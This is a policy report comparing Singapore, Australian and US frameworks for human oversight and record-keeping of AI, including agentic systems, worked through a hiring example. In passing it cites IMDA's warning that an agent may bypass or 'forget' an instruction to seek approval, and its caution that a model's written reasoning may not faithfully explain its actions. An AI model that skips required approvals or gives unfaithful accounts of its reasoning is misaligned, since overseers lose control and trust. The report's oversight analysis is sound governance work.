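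The black box recorder in a self-driving car logs when the system takes control and when it asks the driver to take over. An equivalent for hiring would log each application that the recruiter took over from the software, so an investigator could see that this happened with, for example, 50 of 1,000 applications. PDPC's audit trail comes close to a decision record because an AI-augmented decision includes the person's part in it. But PDPC, like the Japanese ministries, does not list the reviewer's name or reasons among the contents of the record.

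PDPC regards traceability as resource-intensive and possibly relevant only to certain features. The company chooses those features partly by the probability and severity of harm. An employer that underestimates the harm therefore involves fewer people in the process and keeps fewer records that anyone could use to discover the mistake.

One of the framework's company cases, about hiring, illustrates what complete records make possible. pymetrics, which builds models to assess job applicants, applies the American "four-fifths rule", which requires a model to select every legally protected group at a rate at least 80% of the majority group's. The company repeats the test on real applicants after deployment. Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply, and 33 men and 17 women reach the top 50. Their selection rates are 5.5% and 4.25%, a ratio of 77%, so the model fails. If one more woman and one fewer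 man had reached the top 50, the ratio would be 84% and the model would pass.

The employer can do this calculation only if it knows the outcome and sex of every applicant, including the 950. Even if the system passed, it could still have misjudged applicant 612 for some unrelated reason. PDPC presents the case as an example of managing biased data and does not mention which degree of human involvement pymetrics or its clients chose.

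### Why approving every step fails

The 2020 method suits a system that makes one decision at a time. An AI agent takes many actions in a row, and each can go wrong. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) adapts the earlier advice to such systems. It comes from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which also acts as PDPC under Singapore's data protection statute, so the same body is responsible for both frameworks. IMDA published the first version in January 2026. After comments from more than 60 companies, it released version 1.5 on 20 May and updated it on 5 June.

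Both versions acknowledge that continuous human oversight of everything agents do "becomes impractical at scale". In the hiring example, suppose the employer uses an agent that takes eight steps for each application, from opening the file to sending a letter. For 1,000 applications, that is 8,000 actions. A recruiter who spent 20 seconds approving each action would need about 44 hours, nearly as long as the 50 hours it would take to read every application without AI.

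Checking only the final output is quicker but catches fewer mistakes. IMDA warns that a mistake in one step can spread to later ones, as when an agent invents an inventory figure and then orders far too many goods. If each of the eight steps is right 99% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, about 77 of the 1,000 applications will contain at least one mistake. A reviewer who reads only the rejection letter won't see it, because the letter reads the same whether the agent understood applicant 612's career or overlooked the second page of the résumé.

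Agents also act too fast for people to catch every unauthorised action in time, and IMDA expects constant approval requests to lead to automation bias and "alert fatigue". It therefore recommends limiting in advance what an agent can do, requiring human approval only for significant actions and having software monitor the rest.

### Limits on an agent's powers

IMDA still considers the probability and severity of harm but names factors that affect each. Severity depends on how much error the business can tolerate, whether the agent can see sensitive data, whether it can change data or only read it, and whether anyone can undo its actions. Probability rises with the agent's freedom to plan its own work, its exposure to outside systems and the complexity of the task. Version 1.5 adds the use of agents from an external supplier as a factor, since the company may know little about how they work.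 This factor would apply to our employer.

Dayos, a software company, used a similar assessment for an agent that handles its internal IT requests. It scored each type of request by severity, reversibility and the feasibility of human review, two of which PDPC had mentioned only in a footnote in 2020. The agent handles 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer checks a selection of them every two weeks. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent proposes a solution and an engineer has to approve it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

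Dayos classes both access requests and password resets as fully reversible. That seems optimistic for access requests, because people still know what they read before their access was withdrawn. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence costs but gives no figure for requests that the agent resolved wrongly.

IMDA recommends giving an agent only the tools and data it needs, having it follow a set procedure where one exists, and preparing a way to take it offline. It prefers limits that the software enforces over written instructions. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, it explains that an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction to ask for approval. The employer's agent might send letters even if told not to, but it can't send them without access to the mail server.

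Terminal 3, a data privacy company, strictly limits what its payroll agent can do. Before each monthly run, the director of human resources issues a digital credential that defines which employee records the agent may use and the maximum total it may transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential, blocks any that exceed it and also records the blocked attempts. The credential limits the damage the agent can do, but the agent could still pay the wrong amount without exceeding the maximum.

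### Who answers for an agent

If several agents share one account, the company cannot tell from its log which one rejected applicant 612. IMDA recommends giving each agent a unique identity, keeping a central register of all agents, and recording whether an agent acted independently or on behalf of a particular user. Users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. For example, a recruiter who is not allowed to open medical files cannot authorise an agent to open them. The company should record any authority the recruiter does delegate.

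The agent's identity should also lead to someone accountable. In January IMDA wrote that the identity "may need to be tied" to a supervising agent, a human user or a department, and in May IMDA changed this to "should be". Neither wording guarantees a named person. If the employer registers the agent under "Human Resources", applicant 612 can find the department but not a person responsible for the letter. If the employer registers it under another agent, the applicant has to find out who is responsible for that second agent.

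### Approval checkpoints

An approval checkpoint is a point at which an agent must wait for a person's consent before it continues. IMDA suggests checkpoints for:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, final decisions in high-risk fields like healthcare, and anything that may create liability;
- irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently, making payments or sending communications;
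- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median;
- actions for which the user has asked to give approval, such as purchases above a certain amount.

Requests for approval should be short and clear, without long logs or raw data. In version 1.5, IMDA adds that they should make the risk clear, for example with a confidence score. Approving or rejecting is enough for a simple action, but it may be better to let the person edit a complicated plan first. For high-risk actions, the company can require the person to write a justification before approving or rejecting. This is the closest thing to a decision record in either framework, because it captures the reviewer's reason at the time of the decision.

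IMDA does not discuss the risk that a request can be too short to support the informed decision that PDPC expects from a human in the loop. For example, "Reject applicant 612? Score 41, confidence high" is easy to digest but omits the application and the factors behind the score. A short request should therefore link to both.

CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, has checkpoints of this kind. It can read files freely but needs approval to edit them or run commands, and it explains complicated commands in plain language. In one sample explanation in IMDA's framework, it describes a database backup as read-only, although the command also writes a new file. This is harmless because the database itself doesn't change, but a reviewer who can't read the command must rely on the summary.

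CodeBuddy lets some approvals last to avoid tiring its users. Permission to edit files covers one session, and permission for a type of command can be permanent, though the software may prompt the user again if a later command looks suspicious. Nobody examines the later actions that a lasting approval covers.

Version 1.5 adds that the system should deny an action by default if the supervisor is unreachable or if the agent attempts something new that the company has no approval policy for. For example, the rejections should wait if the recruiter is ill and can't be reached.

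### Audits of the reviewers

IMDA recommends regular audits of whether human oversight works, and in version 1.5 it suggests what to measure. One measure is the override rate, the share of agent actions that reviewers reject or modify. A low rate may mean that reviewers approve actions without thinking. Very short response times may indicate fatigue or automation bias, and reviewers whose decisions differ greatly from their colleagues' may also deserve a closer look.

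The override rate is hard to interpret on its own. If the agent wrongly proposes to reject 19 of the 950 applicants, a perfect recruiter overrides it 19 times, a rate of 2%. A recruiter who overrides 19 proposals at random has the same rate but will probably correct none of the mistakes. The auditor therefore has to look at which proposals the recruiter changed. The auditor could slip in a few applications that experienced recruiters have already judged and see whether the recruiter notices when the agent gets them wrong, though IMDA does not mention this method.

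Reviewers also need to know the subject well enough to judge what the agent did, and they need training in how agents fail. IMDA, like the Japanese ministries, cautions that the reasoning a model writes out may not faithfully explain its actions.

### What to log and when to halt the agent

IMDA advises companies to log each step of an agent's work and its exchanges with other agents, so that they can find where a failure began. It lets each company set the details according to its objectives, such as stopping the agent in time or finding faults, and recommends giving priority to high-risk activities like payments and database changes. An employer that logs only for its own objectives might not keep the records it would need to answer applicant 612.

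A busy agent produces logs faster than anyone can read them. IMDA suggests automatic alerts, for example when an agent attempts unauthorised access or calls the same tool too often in a set period. Statistical methods or other agents can look for behaviour that fixed thresholds would miss. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, while a serious one might halt the agent until a person assesses the situation.

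IMDA also recommends introducing agents gradually. Rajah & Tann, a law firm, contributed to version 1.5 of the framework. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* (2026) describes how GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, gradually introduced coding agents. GovTech first gave them only to its own employees, for low-risk systems and without external tools. During this phase, it built central logging and found ways to reduce the mental effort of approvals.

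### An agent that sends the rejections

Suppose the employer's agent now reads the applications, scores them, writes to the applicants and sends the letters itself. Following IMDA's advice, the employer might treat its actions like this:

| Agent's action | Consequence of a mistake | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|
| Read and score an application | The employer can score it again | No approval; log the step and check samples |
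| Draft a rejection | None until the letter goes out | No approval; keep the draft |
| Send a rejection | The applicant may give up or take another job | Approval by a recruiter before sending |
| Delete an application | The employer loses the evidence | No permission to delete |

The recruiter will tire if the agent asks them to approve each of the 950 rejections separately, but can press "reject all" if it asks only once. The employer could sort the rejections first. Suppose 400 applicants lack a licence that the job legally requires, 200 have unusual careers or uncertain scores, and 350 have low scores. The recruiter can check the licence rule and a few of the cases it covers, then read the 200 unusual or uncertain applications in full, which takes ten hours.

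The 350 rejected applications are harder to check. Reading a random sample of 50 takes two and a half hours. If the agent has wrongly rejected 18 of the 350, the sample has about a 94% chance of including at least one of them, but if it has wrongly rejected only four, the chance is about 46%. The other 300 applications still go unread, so no human is meaningfully in the loop for those applicants. The employer could also hold all the letters for two days so that the recruiter can correct any error found in that time before applicants hear of it.

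X0PA, a recruitment software company, gives its clients' staff checkpoints at shortlisting and at final selection. It trains them to expect its agents to make mistakes about non-standard careers and candidates with little data. Its description in IMDA's framework leaves open whether a recruiter who approves a shortlist also looks at the people left off it, which is the question that matters to the 950. Workday's recruiting agent, according to Rajah & Tann, shows users its reasoning. Both companies are describing their own products, and their accounts are good evidence that a supplier can build such features. However, X0PA does not report how often recruiters disagree with its agents or how often the recruiters are right when they do.

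The two frameworks answer the four questions differently. Under the 2020 framework, whether a decision calls for a person depends on how severe the employer considers a wrong rejection. The framework for agents calls for a person's approval before any of the 950 letters is sent, because IMDA lists sending communications as an irreversible action. The recruiter should be able to understand and override the agent's proposals, and have the knowledge and training to do so, but neither framework sets a minimum time per application. The employer should keep an audit trail of its AI-augmented decisions and a log of the agent's actions, identity and delegated authority. For high-risk approvals, having the recruiter write down reasons is only an option. PDPC recommends keeping records for periods relevant to the industry, and IMDA's January text sets no period. Applicant 612 may receive an explanation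 and a human review if the employer follows PDPC's advice to consider offering them, but gains no right to see the logs.

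## Australia's move from ten guardrails to six practices

Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources set out ten recommendations, which it called "guardrails", in its *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024). Thirteen months later, the National Artificial Intelligence Centre (NAIC) condensed them into six voluntary "practices" in *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025). The new guidance keeps a separate heading for human control but drops the one for record-keeping.

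Singapore's PDPC lets an employer decide how harmful a wrong rejection is. NAIC leaves less room for that judgment. It contrasts software that suggests when to reorder stock, which tends to be low-risk, with a tool that prioritises job applicants, which can deny a suitable person a job. An employer that follows NAIC's guidance can hardly rate its applicant-scoring software as low-risk.

### The standard of 2024

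The department published the standard on 5 September 2024. The industry minister, Ed Husic, was also consulting on ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. *Australia Proposes Mandatory Guardrails for AI* (Abbott, 2024) lists keeping humans in the loop and a right to challenge automated decisions among them. The first nine voluntary guardrails closely matched the proposed mandatory ones, so a company could prepare for the law by following the standard. This may be why the department often wrote as if it were drafting a law. It wrote that organisations "must maintain records", for example, although the standard created no new legal duties.

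Guardrail 5 dealt with human control. Before putting a system into use, a company was to write down what oversight, intervention, monitoring and competence the system would need, and to revisit these requirements later. It was to make a suitably competent person accountable for each system and give that person the authority to intervene and the necessary tools and resources. It was also to decide which teams would buy, run and maintain the system and who would oversee third parties' work, and to train users and monitoring staff as needed. Its contract with the supplier was to set out who would oversee what.

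Like Japan's clause on controllability, all of this concerned the system as a whole, so a business could have met it by having a well-trained manager who could suspend the scoring software. The department came closest to addressing individual decisions in guardrail 4, on testing, where it wrote that high-impact decisions "may warrant direct human oversight".

Guardrail 9 called for records that would let third parties judge whether a company was following the standard. The company was to keep an inventory of its AI systems, with eleven kinds of information about each:

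- the people accountable for it
- its purpose and business goals
- its capabilities and limitations
- its technical requirements and components
- its technical specifications
- the datasets used to train and test it, and their origin
- acceptance criteria and test results
- risks, potential impacts and controls
- impact assessments
- audits
- dates of review

Seven further items called for companies to document each system's goals, scope, risks, technical design, testing and human controls in enough detail for outsiders to follow. Guardrail 4 added two more, which called for companies to keep "auditable monitoring logs" of their activities, the feedback they received and the actions they took, and to manage the versions and security of their documents.

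Nearly all of these records are system documentation. A monitoring log might show that a manager looked into a complaint in March, but not necessarily what score applicant 612 received. The department did not ask for an event log of individual outputs or for a decision record.

### Why the government rewrote the standard

NAIC collected feedback from industry in 2024 and 2025. Companies with more experience of AI found the standard useful as a benchmark for their own procedures. Most of the others wanted something shorter and more practical that people without technical training could follow, especially those in small firms. NAIC also wanted to cover developers, which the department had promised to do in the next version. It cites a survey in which far more organisations endorsed ethical AI than practised it.

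A ten-page text may well do more good than a sixty-page one if small firms will read only the shorter one. But NAIC offers no evidence that firms failed to act because the standard was too long, rather than because they lacked staff or saw no penalty for ignoring it.

The new guidance, published on 21 October 2025, has two versions. NAIC wrote the short one, Foundations, for organisations in the early stages of adopting AI, such as small businesses and not-for-profits. The longer implementation guidance is for governance professionals and technical experts. NAIC does not use staff numbers or turnover to decide which version applies, so a large company that is new to AI can begin with Foundations.

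### What "Maintain human control" involves

The sixth practice, "Maintain human control", depends partly on actions that NAIC placed under accountability and monitoring. The table brings them together. Foundations divides its actions into "getting started" and "next steps", which the table labels "later".

| Action | Foundations | Implementation guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Name an overseer | A senior leader for all AI use; later, a specific person for each system | Document who is accountable for each system, including its continuing human control |
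| Give authority and training | Enough authority for the senior leader; later, training for anyone who uses or oversees the AI | Define each accountable person's skills and authority, and provide resources; train users and overseers in the system's limits and failure modes |
| Set points of intervention | Clear points at which people can step in | Document oversight requirements before deployment; decide when to intervene with a view to ending use, and who manages this |
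| Stop or override | Be able to pause, override, roll back or shut down the system | Developers build in the means of control and intervention |
| Plan a fallback | Later, keep critical functions running if the AI fails or is retired | Assess the effects of a shutdown, inform the people concerned and keep alternatives ready |

Foundations, the version for beginners, is clearer about individual decisions. In it, NAIC asks companies to match oversight to the system's autonomy and to the stakes. This "could mean" automated monitoring where little is at stake and "mandatory human review for high-stakes decisions". The wording leaves employers a choice, but NAIC's own examples would make it hard to justify treating a job application as low-stakes. The longer implementation guidance contains no such action, and NAIC also left out the department's earlier sentence on high-impact decisions. A large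 employer that reads only the implementation guidance could therefore conclude that having a capable manager in charge of the system is enough.

NAIC made a smaller change to an item on oversight throughout a system's life, shortening the 2024 wording "meaningful human oversight" to "human oversight". The summary of the practice still includes "meaningful", so the change probably matters little.

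In the implementation guidance, the two items on building control mechanisms apply only to developers. One covers ordinary intervention while a system is running. The other covers systemic risks and new capabilities, with examples that include pausing the system and restricting the tools it can access. NAIC also expects the person who oversees a system to know how to override it, which is impossible if the supplier never built an override. An employer should check that one exists before buying the system. For scoring software, the most useful control may be as simple as a switch that stops automatic rejection messages while scoring continues.

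A weakness of Foundations is that it makes human review a first step but leaves training the reviewers until later. A small firm that follows this order could have a recruiter review all 950 rejections before anyone has explained where the software tends to fail, so the recruiter would have little reason to doubt a low score.

A written fallback plan is also not enough on its own, because an employer that withdraws its software in the middle of a hiring round needs people free to read the applications. The implementation guidance for retiring a system includes choosing how to extract the data and deciding which information to preserve. This matters most to an employer that subscribes to a service, because applicant 612's score may disappear when the supplier closes the account.

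### Where the record-keeping items went

NAIC states that it integrated all of the standard's practices into the new guidance, and it provides a crosswalk, a table that matches the standard's items to those in the guidance. Several numbers in the crosswalk don't fit the published text. For example, it matches the old item on technical details to 4.5.1, which does not exist; the corresponding text is in 4.3.1. The following table is therefore based on the wording of the items.

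| Item in the 2024 standard | Present place | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of AI systems (9.1.1) | AI register (4.1.1) | Kept, with one kind of information replaced |
| Goals, desired outcomes and obligations of each system (9.2.1) | AI register (4.1.1) | Weakened: only purpose and goals remain for each system |
| Intended use, limitations and context (9.2.2) | AI register (4.1.1) and scope (2.1.4) | Kept, with foreseeable misuse added |
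| Risks and how the company reduces them (9.2.3) | AI register (4.1.1) and risk management (3.2.2, 3.3.1) | Kept |
| Technical details, if necessary from the supplier (9.2.4) | Transparency (4.3.1) | Kept, without the examples |
| Test methods and results (9.2.5) | Testing (5.1.3, 5.1.4) | Kept |
| Accountable people and mechanisms of human control (9.2.6) | Accountability (1.1.1) and monitoring (5.2.5) | Names kept; description of the mechanisms weakened |
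| Enough detail for third parties (9.2.7) | AI register (4.1.1) | Weakened: enough detail for "key stakeholders" |
| Auditable monitoring logs (4.4.3) | None | Dropped |
| Management of document versions and security (4.1.3) | None | Dropped |

The AI register, a central list of all the AI that an organisation uses, keeps most of the old inventory. It still has eleven kinds of information, but NAIC replaced "technical specifications" with the system's origin, fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model to a particular task) and updates. The new entry is useful for tracing faults. Suppose the supplier changed its model on 3 June and good candidates began to receive low scores that week. The employer could find the update in a dated entry, although the register would not show which applicants the update affected.

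NAIC slightly strengthened the guidance on testing records. The department had already required the accountable person to authorise each system before use, and NAIC now asks for that authorisation in writing, with reasons based on the test results. Only this part of the implementation guidance comes close to asking for a decision record, and the decision is about the software rather than an applicant.

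The six practices are less specific than the ten guardrails about documenting human control. Under the guardrails, an employer was to document both the accountable people and the mechanisms through which they control the system. It should still document their names, but the mechanisms are now covered only by a general item on "monitoring requirements including human oversight". That item also replaced a separate one under guardrail 10, under which companies were to define the stages at which they needed meaningful human oversight.

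The two items marked as dropped may have disappeared by accident. The crosswalk refers readers to an introductory section called "Documentation and record keeping", but the implementation guidance has no section of that name. Foundations partly fills the gap, since NAIC tells its readers to document every activity they carry out under the six practices. The implementation guidance still says companies should document serious incidents, but it no longer tells them to log routine monitoring.

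Such a log could decide a dispute about oversight. If a manager checks the scores every Friday and once halted the rejections because of them, the log is the employer's best evidence that a human was over the loop. Without it, the employer can produce the manager's name, the training certificate and the original test results, but these don't prove that the manager ever checked the scores.

### Small and large firms

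The two versions differ mainly in how much paperwork they involve. A small firm starts with a simple screening of its AI uses, while the implementation guidance calls for a full risk framework and a documented assessment of each system. A small firm can ask its supplier for proof of testing, but a larger one should obtain the methods and results and compare them with its own acceptance criteria. NAIC also tells readers of Foundations that they needn't do everything at once.

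The register in Foundations is less detailed but covers a lot of software, including AI built into other products such as human resources systems. So if a small employer's personnel software begins to score applicants after an update, the employer should add it to the register. Singapore's 2020 framework arguably leaves this case out.

Lighter procedures suit a small firm's budget, but a small employer can harm an applicant as much as a large one can. A company with 15 staff can advertise one attractive job and receive 1,000 applications. Foundations partly addresses this by including human review and a channel for challenging AI decisions in "getting started". It leaves explaining AI outcomes to "next steps", so an applicant might be able to challenge a rejection before the firm can explain it.

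### The decision on mandatory guardrails

The government never enacted the mandatory guardrails. Tim Ayres replaced Husic as industry minister in May 2025, and in December the government published a National AI Plan that relies on existing laws, most of which apply to any technology. The plan's safety chapter, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, makes regulators responsible for AI harms in their own fields, with advice from a new AI Safety Institute. It lists the Guidance for AI Adoption among the measures to promote responsible practice but does not mention the guardrails. The government promised to intervene if more regulation proved necessary.

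Observers disagreed about whether the government had abandoned the guardrails for good. The law firm Mallesons, in *Australia's AI Plan*, concluded that the guardrails would not progress, but noted that the national AI plan did not explicitly rule out an AI Act. Another firm, MinterEllison, in *Australia introduces a national AI plan*, took the plan as confirmation that there would be no such Act. The news site Region (2025) reported that Ayres described the guardrails as on hold. A year later, the government has not revived them, so the result for employers is the same either way.

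The government has since returned to legislation, but for different companies. In July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced national AI standards, with a bill expected in early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. On 10 November he also announced mandatory safeguards for frontier AI companies and a regulator to enforce them. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) lists independent evaluation of models, security controls and rapid notification of incidents. The government defines frontier AI companies as developers of the most advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). That definition excludes an employer that buys scoring software. Ministers are also preparing a framework for automated decisions, but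 it covers only federal agencies, according to the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*.

One new legal duty does apply to employers. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must disclose certain automated decisions in their privacy policies (Neely, 2026, *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*). The duty applies when a computer program makes, or substantially helps to make, a decision that could significantly affect someone. Human review of the output does not exempt a decision, so an employer can't avoid disclosure by having a recruiter approve the rejections. Applicant 612 will be able to learn from the privacy policy that such a system exists, but not what it did with an individual application.

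Critics of the plan doubt that existing law is sufficient. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* reports that legal and academic experts warned about high-stakes automated decisions, while supporters praised the plan's emphasis on innovation. Henry Fraser, writing for the ADM+S Centre, objects that the government did not acknowledge the contradiction with its earlier position. He adds that the government spent 15 months and $200,000 convening an AI expert body before scrapping it in February 2026. In AAP's *Transformative national AI plan set to be released*, Nicholas Davis of the University of Technology Sydney welcomes the plan's direction but warns that Australians could remain exposed to harm without further reform, especially of privacy law.

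The hiring example supports part of each side's case. If the scoring software marks down women, anti-discrimination law already applies, and the employer cannot blame the software. But if the software misreads applicant 612's last job title, the applicant has been treated badly but not discriminated against, and none of the general laws that NAIC lists specifically requires a person to read the application. Even a discrimination claim needs evidence, such as the scores and outcomes of men and women. A government that relies on existing laws therefore has good reason to recommend thorough logs, but NAIC recommends fewer logs in its implementation guidance than the department did in 2024.

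### The thousand applications in Australia

Under Foundations, the decision to reject an applicant probably calls for human review, including for the 950. Under the implementation guidance, the employer decides whether review is needed through its own risk assessment. The recruiter should know the system's limits, when to intervene and how to override it, and the person accountable for the system should have enough authority and resources. NAIC sets no minimum time per application. The employer should enter the software in its AI register and keep its risk assessments, test results and reasons for deployment, but neither version specifically calls for a log of applicant 612's score or the recruiter's reasons. NAIC sets no retention period, and it intends the register to inform "key stakeholders" but doesn't give applicants access to it. Applicant 612 should learn that the employer uses AI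 and have a way to challenge the rejection, but gains no right to see the records behind it.

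## The NIST framework in the United States and its links to other guidance

The core of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework describes how an organisation should set, test and document its own rules on human oversight. It does not go as far as Australia's NAIC, which suggests human review for high-stakes decisions.

NIST released its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* on 26 January 2023, after Congress had asked for it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. In it, NIST describes the framework as voluntary and meant for organisations of any size and sector. NIST does not certify companies that follow the framework, whereas auditors can certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Some state laws nevertheless reward companies for using the NIST framework.

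### The four functions

NIST divides the management of AI risk into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. Govern covers policies, roles and training across the organisation. Under this function, an employer would decide who may approve software that scores job applicants and who answers for it. Map involves recording the system's purpose, the people it affects and what could go wrong, such as low scores for applicants who took a career break. The employer then has enough information to make a first decision about whether to use the software.

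Measuring means testing the system before and during use, for example by comparing its scores with the judgement of experienced recruiters. Managing means ranking the risks and acting on them. If the tests confirm that the software undervalues people with career breaks, the employer might stop it from rejecting them automatically.

The functions contain 19 categories and 72 subcategories, which have numbers such as MAP 3.5. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) says that they are not a checklist and that an organisation may select among the categories. An employer could adopt a dozen subcategories and truthfully say that it uses the framework.

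### Separate roles for users and overseers

Under GOVERN 3.2, a company has policies that "define and differentiate" people's roles in overseeing AI and in "human-AI configurations", NIST's term for the ways people and AI systems share a task. NIST's Playbook, a companion collection of suggested actions, expands on this by distinguishing people who oversee a system from people who use it and suggesting standards of proficiency for both.

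In the hiring example, the recruiter who reads the top 50 applications uses the software, and a manager who compares its results across vacancies oversees it. If the recruiter did both jobs, they would be checking a process they depend on to get through the week's work. A small employer may have nobody else to oversee the software, and NIST does not rule out one person doing both jobs.

Clear roles can also protect the recruiter. NIST's references for GOVERN 3.2 include Madeleine Clare Elish's article on "moral crumple zones", a term for people who take the blame for a system they had little control over. A recruiter whose name is on 950 rejections they had no time to read is in that position.

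NIST describes human-AI configurations that range from fully manual to fully autonomous. An AI system may decide by itself, defer to a human expert or give a human decision-maker an additional opinion. The employer's software decides 950 cases by itself and offers an opinion on 50. It would defer if it passed applicants with unusual careers to the recruiter without deciding. The list has no separate entry for PDPC's human over the loop, but a manager who monitors the software has an oversight role that the employer should define under GOVERN 3.2.

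### Tests of the oversight itself

Under MAP 3.5, an organisation should have its human oversight processes "defined, assessed, and documented" in line with its own policies. Assessment is the most demanding of these steps. NIST considers it vitally important in high-stakes settings to evaluate oversight procedures before deployment. It suggests checking whether they are valid and reliable, and testing them again after extensive changes. IMDA's audits examine reviewers who are already at work, whereas NIST's evaluation starts before the software has rejected anyone.

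NIST leaves the design of the test to the company. For a hiring review, validity could mean that recruiters catch the software's mistakes, and reliability could mean that they do so no matter who is on duty. Suppose the employer takes 200 old applications, 20 of which the software wrongly scored too low. Recruiters who see the score first catch 8 of the 20 mistakes, while recruiters who read the application first catch 13. The result favours having recruiters read the application first, but a difference of five could easily be due to chance. If the employer repeated the test with 200 mistakes and the two groups caught 80 and 130, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

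Under a related item, MAP 2.2, the company documents the limits of the system's knowledge and how people may use and oversee its output, so that reviewers have the information they need. If the software cannot interpret foreign qualifications, the recruiter should know this before relying on a score of 41. NIST also suggests testing people and software together under close to real-world conditions. For the employer, that means testing with a recruiter who has the usual number of applications and the usual deadline, because a volunteer with more time would probably do better.

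### Accountability as a risk to examine

MEASURE 2.8 deals with records only indirectly. Under it, a company examines and documents the risks "associated with transparency and accountability". For example, the employer might write that no one could explain a rejection once the supplier had replaced the model. That note would fit the measure's wording even if the employer still kept no scores. Under the manage function, the employer should then decide what to do about the risk.

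myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-2.8* reproduces NIST's reasons for caring about transparency, one of which is that the people who build and operate AI know more about it than the people it affects. Audit logs are among the measures that NIST suggests for this item in the Playbook, but the item itself does not mention them. An employer that reads only the framework could conclude that a well-written risk analysis is enough.

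### When to switch the system off

MANAGE 2.4 calls for mechanisms and clear responsibilities to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose performance or results are inconsistent with its intended use. Superseding a system means bypassing it, for example by having recruiters read applications while the software stays installed. NIST's reasons for such a step include a risk that exceeds the company's tolerance or that the company cannot reduce in time.

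The company chooses the thresholds. Suppose a senior recruiter re-reads 50 random rejections each week and halts the software after finding at least three mistakes. If 2% of rejections are wrong, the recruiter will halt the software in about 8% of weeks. If 10% are wrong, that rises to about 89%. An employer that considers 2% tolerable and 10% intolerable may find this acceptable, but NIST provides neither percentage.

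Whether 950 automatic rejections fall within the intended use also depends on how the employer described that use. They are outside it from the first day if the employer wrote that the software "helps recruiters by ranking applicants", but within it if the employer wrote that the software reduces each pool to 50. A company that documents its purpose narrowly gives its staff a stronger reason to intervene.

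NIST suggests that after shutting down a system, organizations preserve material for forensic, regulatory and legal review, look for the root cause and set criteria for using the system again. The employer should therefore keep the faulty scores after a serious fault.

### Appeals and overrides

MANAGE 4.1 calls for a plan to monitor AI systems after deployment and lists "appeal and override" among the mechanisms the plan should include. In hiring, for example, an appeal lets an applicant ask for a new decision, while an override lets a recruiter replace the software's decision with their own.

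NIST's Playbook lists nine suggested actions for this item, but none explains how an appeal or an override should work. The employer has to decide who considers the appeal, how quickly, and whether that person sees the original score. A second reader who starts from the score of 41 may repeat the first result.

MEASURE 3.3 calls for companies to set up ways for affected communities to report problems and appeal outcomes, and to integrate these into how they evaluate the system. This makes appeals useful to people who never file one. Suppose 40 of the 950 applicants appeal and the recruiter reverses six rejections. The error rate among all rejections may be lower than 15%, because people with strong grounds are probably more likely to appeal. But if five of the six have foreign degrees, the employer has reason to reread the other rejected applications from people with foreign degrees.

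### An arrangement of the company's own

These five subcategories describe a state the organisation should reach, but they don't specify when a person must decide. An employer could define its process as "software rejects every applicant below 60, and a manager reviews monthly totals", assess and document it, and satisfy the literal wording of MAP 3.5. Japan's U-7 i, by contrast, calls for human judgement when a business evaluates people, and IMDA lists sending communications among the actions that may need approval.

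NIST also lets organisations set their own risk tolerance. Under MANAGE 1.3, a company may respond to a high-priority risk by reducing, transferring, avoiding or accepting it. Accepting a risk is reasonable when the company bears the loss, but here the applicants bear much of it. MANAGE 1.4 calls for documenting the remaining risks to those who acquire a system and to its end users. The end user here is the recruiter, so this item does not clearly cover applicant 612, although other parts of the framework address harm to affected individuals.

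There is a good case for not setting a threshold. The same framework has to serve a hospital, a bank and a shop, and NIST acknowledges that questions remain about how to combine people and automation. A fixed rule could require useless approvals in one business and leave dangerous decisions unreviewed in another. The drawback, as in Japan, is that an applicant learns little from a company's statement that it follows the framework.

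Agencies with a narrower remit can give more specific guidance. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervises national banks, and its framework for examiners, OCC (2026), has sections on human-in-the-loop controls, auditability and illustrative risk tiers. An examiner can ask a bank to show its controls, whereas NIST does not inspect the companies that use its framework.

### The evidence a company would hold

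The Playbook gives a better idea of the paperwork. NIST lets organisations use as many or as few of its suggestions as they like, and the following table shows the records an employer would keep if it followed them.

| Item | Evidence at the employer | What it could show about applicant 612 |
|---|---|---|
| GOVERN 3.2 | Roles, proficiency standards and the chosen level of human involvement | Whether anyone was supposed to read the application |
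| MAP 3.5 | Functions that need oversight, and tests of the review process | How well reviewers caught mistakes in a test, but not whether anyone checked this case |
| MEASURE 2.8 | Analysis of accountability risks, and perhaps audit logs | The score, if the employer kept the logs |
| MANAGE 2.4 | Thresholds for a shutdown, the people responsible and material preserved afterwards | Whether the software should have been running at the time |
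| MANAGE 4.1 | Monitoring plan, reported problems and the responses to them | Whether the applicant complained and what the employer did |

Most of this evidence concerns the system as a whole. NIST suggests asking how far an organisation has documented "the appropriate level of human involvement in AI-augmented decision-making", which covers the process but not who decided about an individual applicant. None of the five subcategories specifically calls for a record of the recruiter's name and reasons in each case.

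Other Playbook entries fill some of the gaps. An inventory of AI systems, similar to NAIC's AI register, should show when the supplier last refreshed the model. For incidents and errors, NIST suggests two databases. One lists reported problems, with dates, severity and responses, and the other lists system changes, with the reason for each change and how the company tested it.

NIST suggests policies for preserving the data needed to understand a retired system, such as its predictions and explanations. Applicant 612's score is one such prediction. The company decides where and for how long to store this material.

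### The revision and the newer texts

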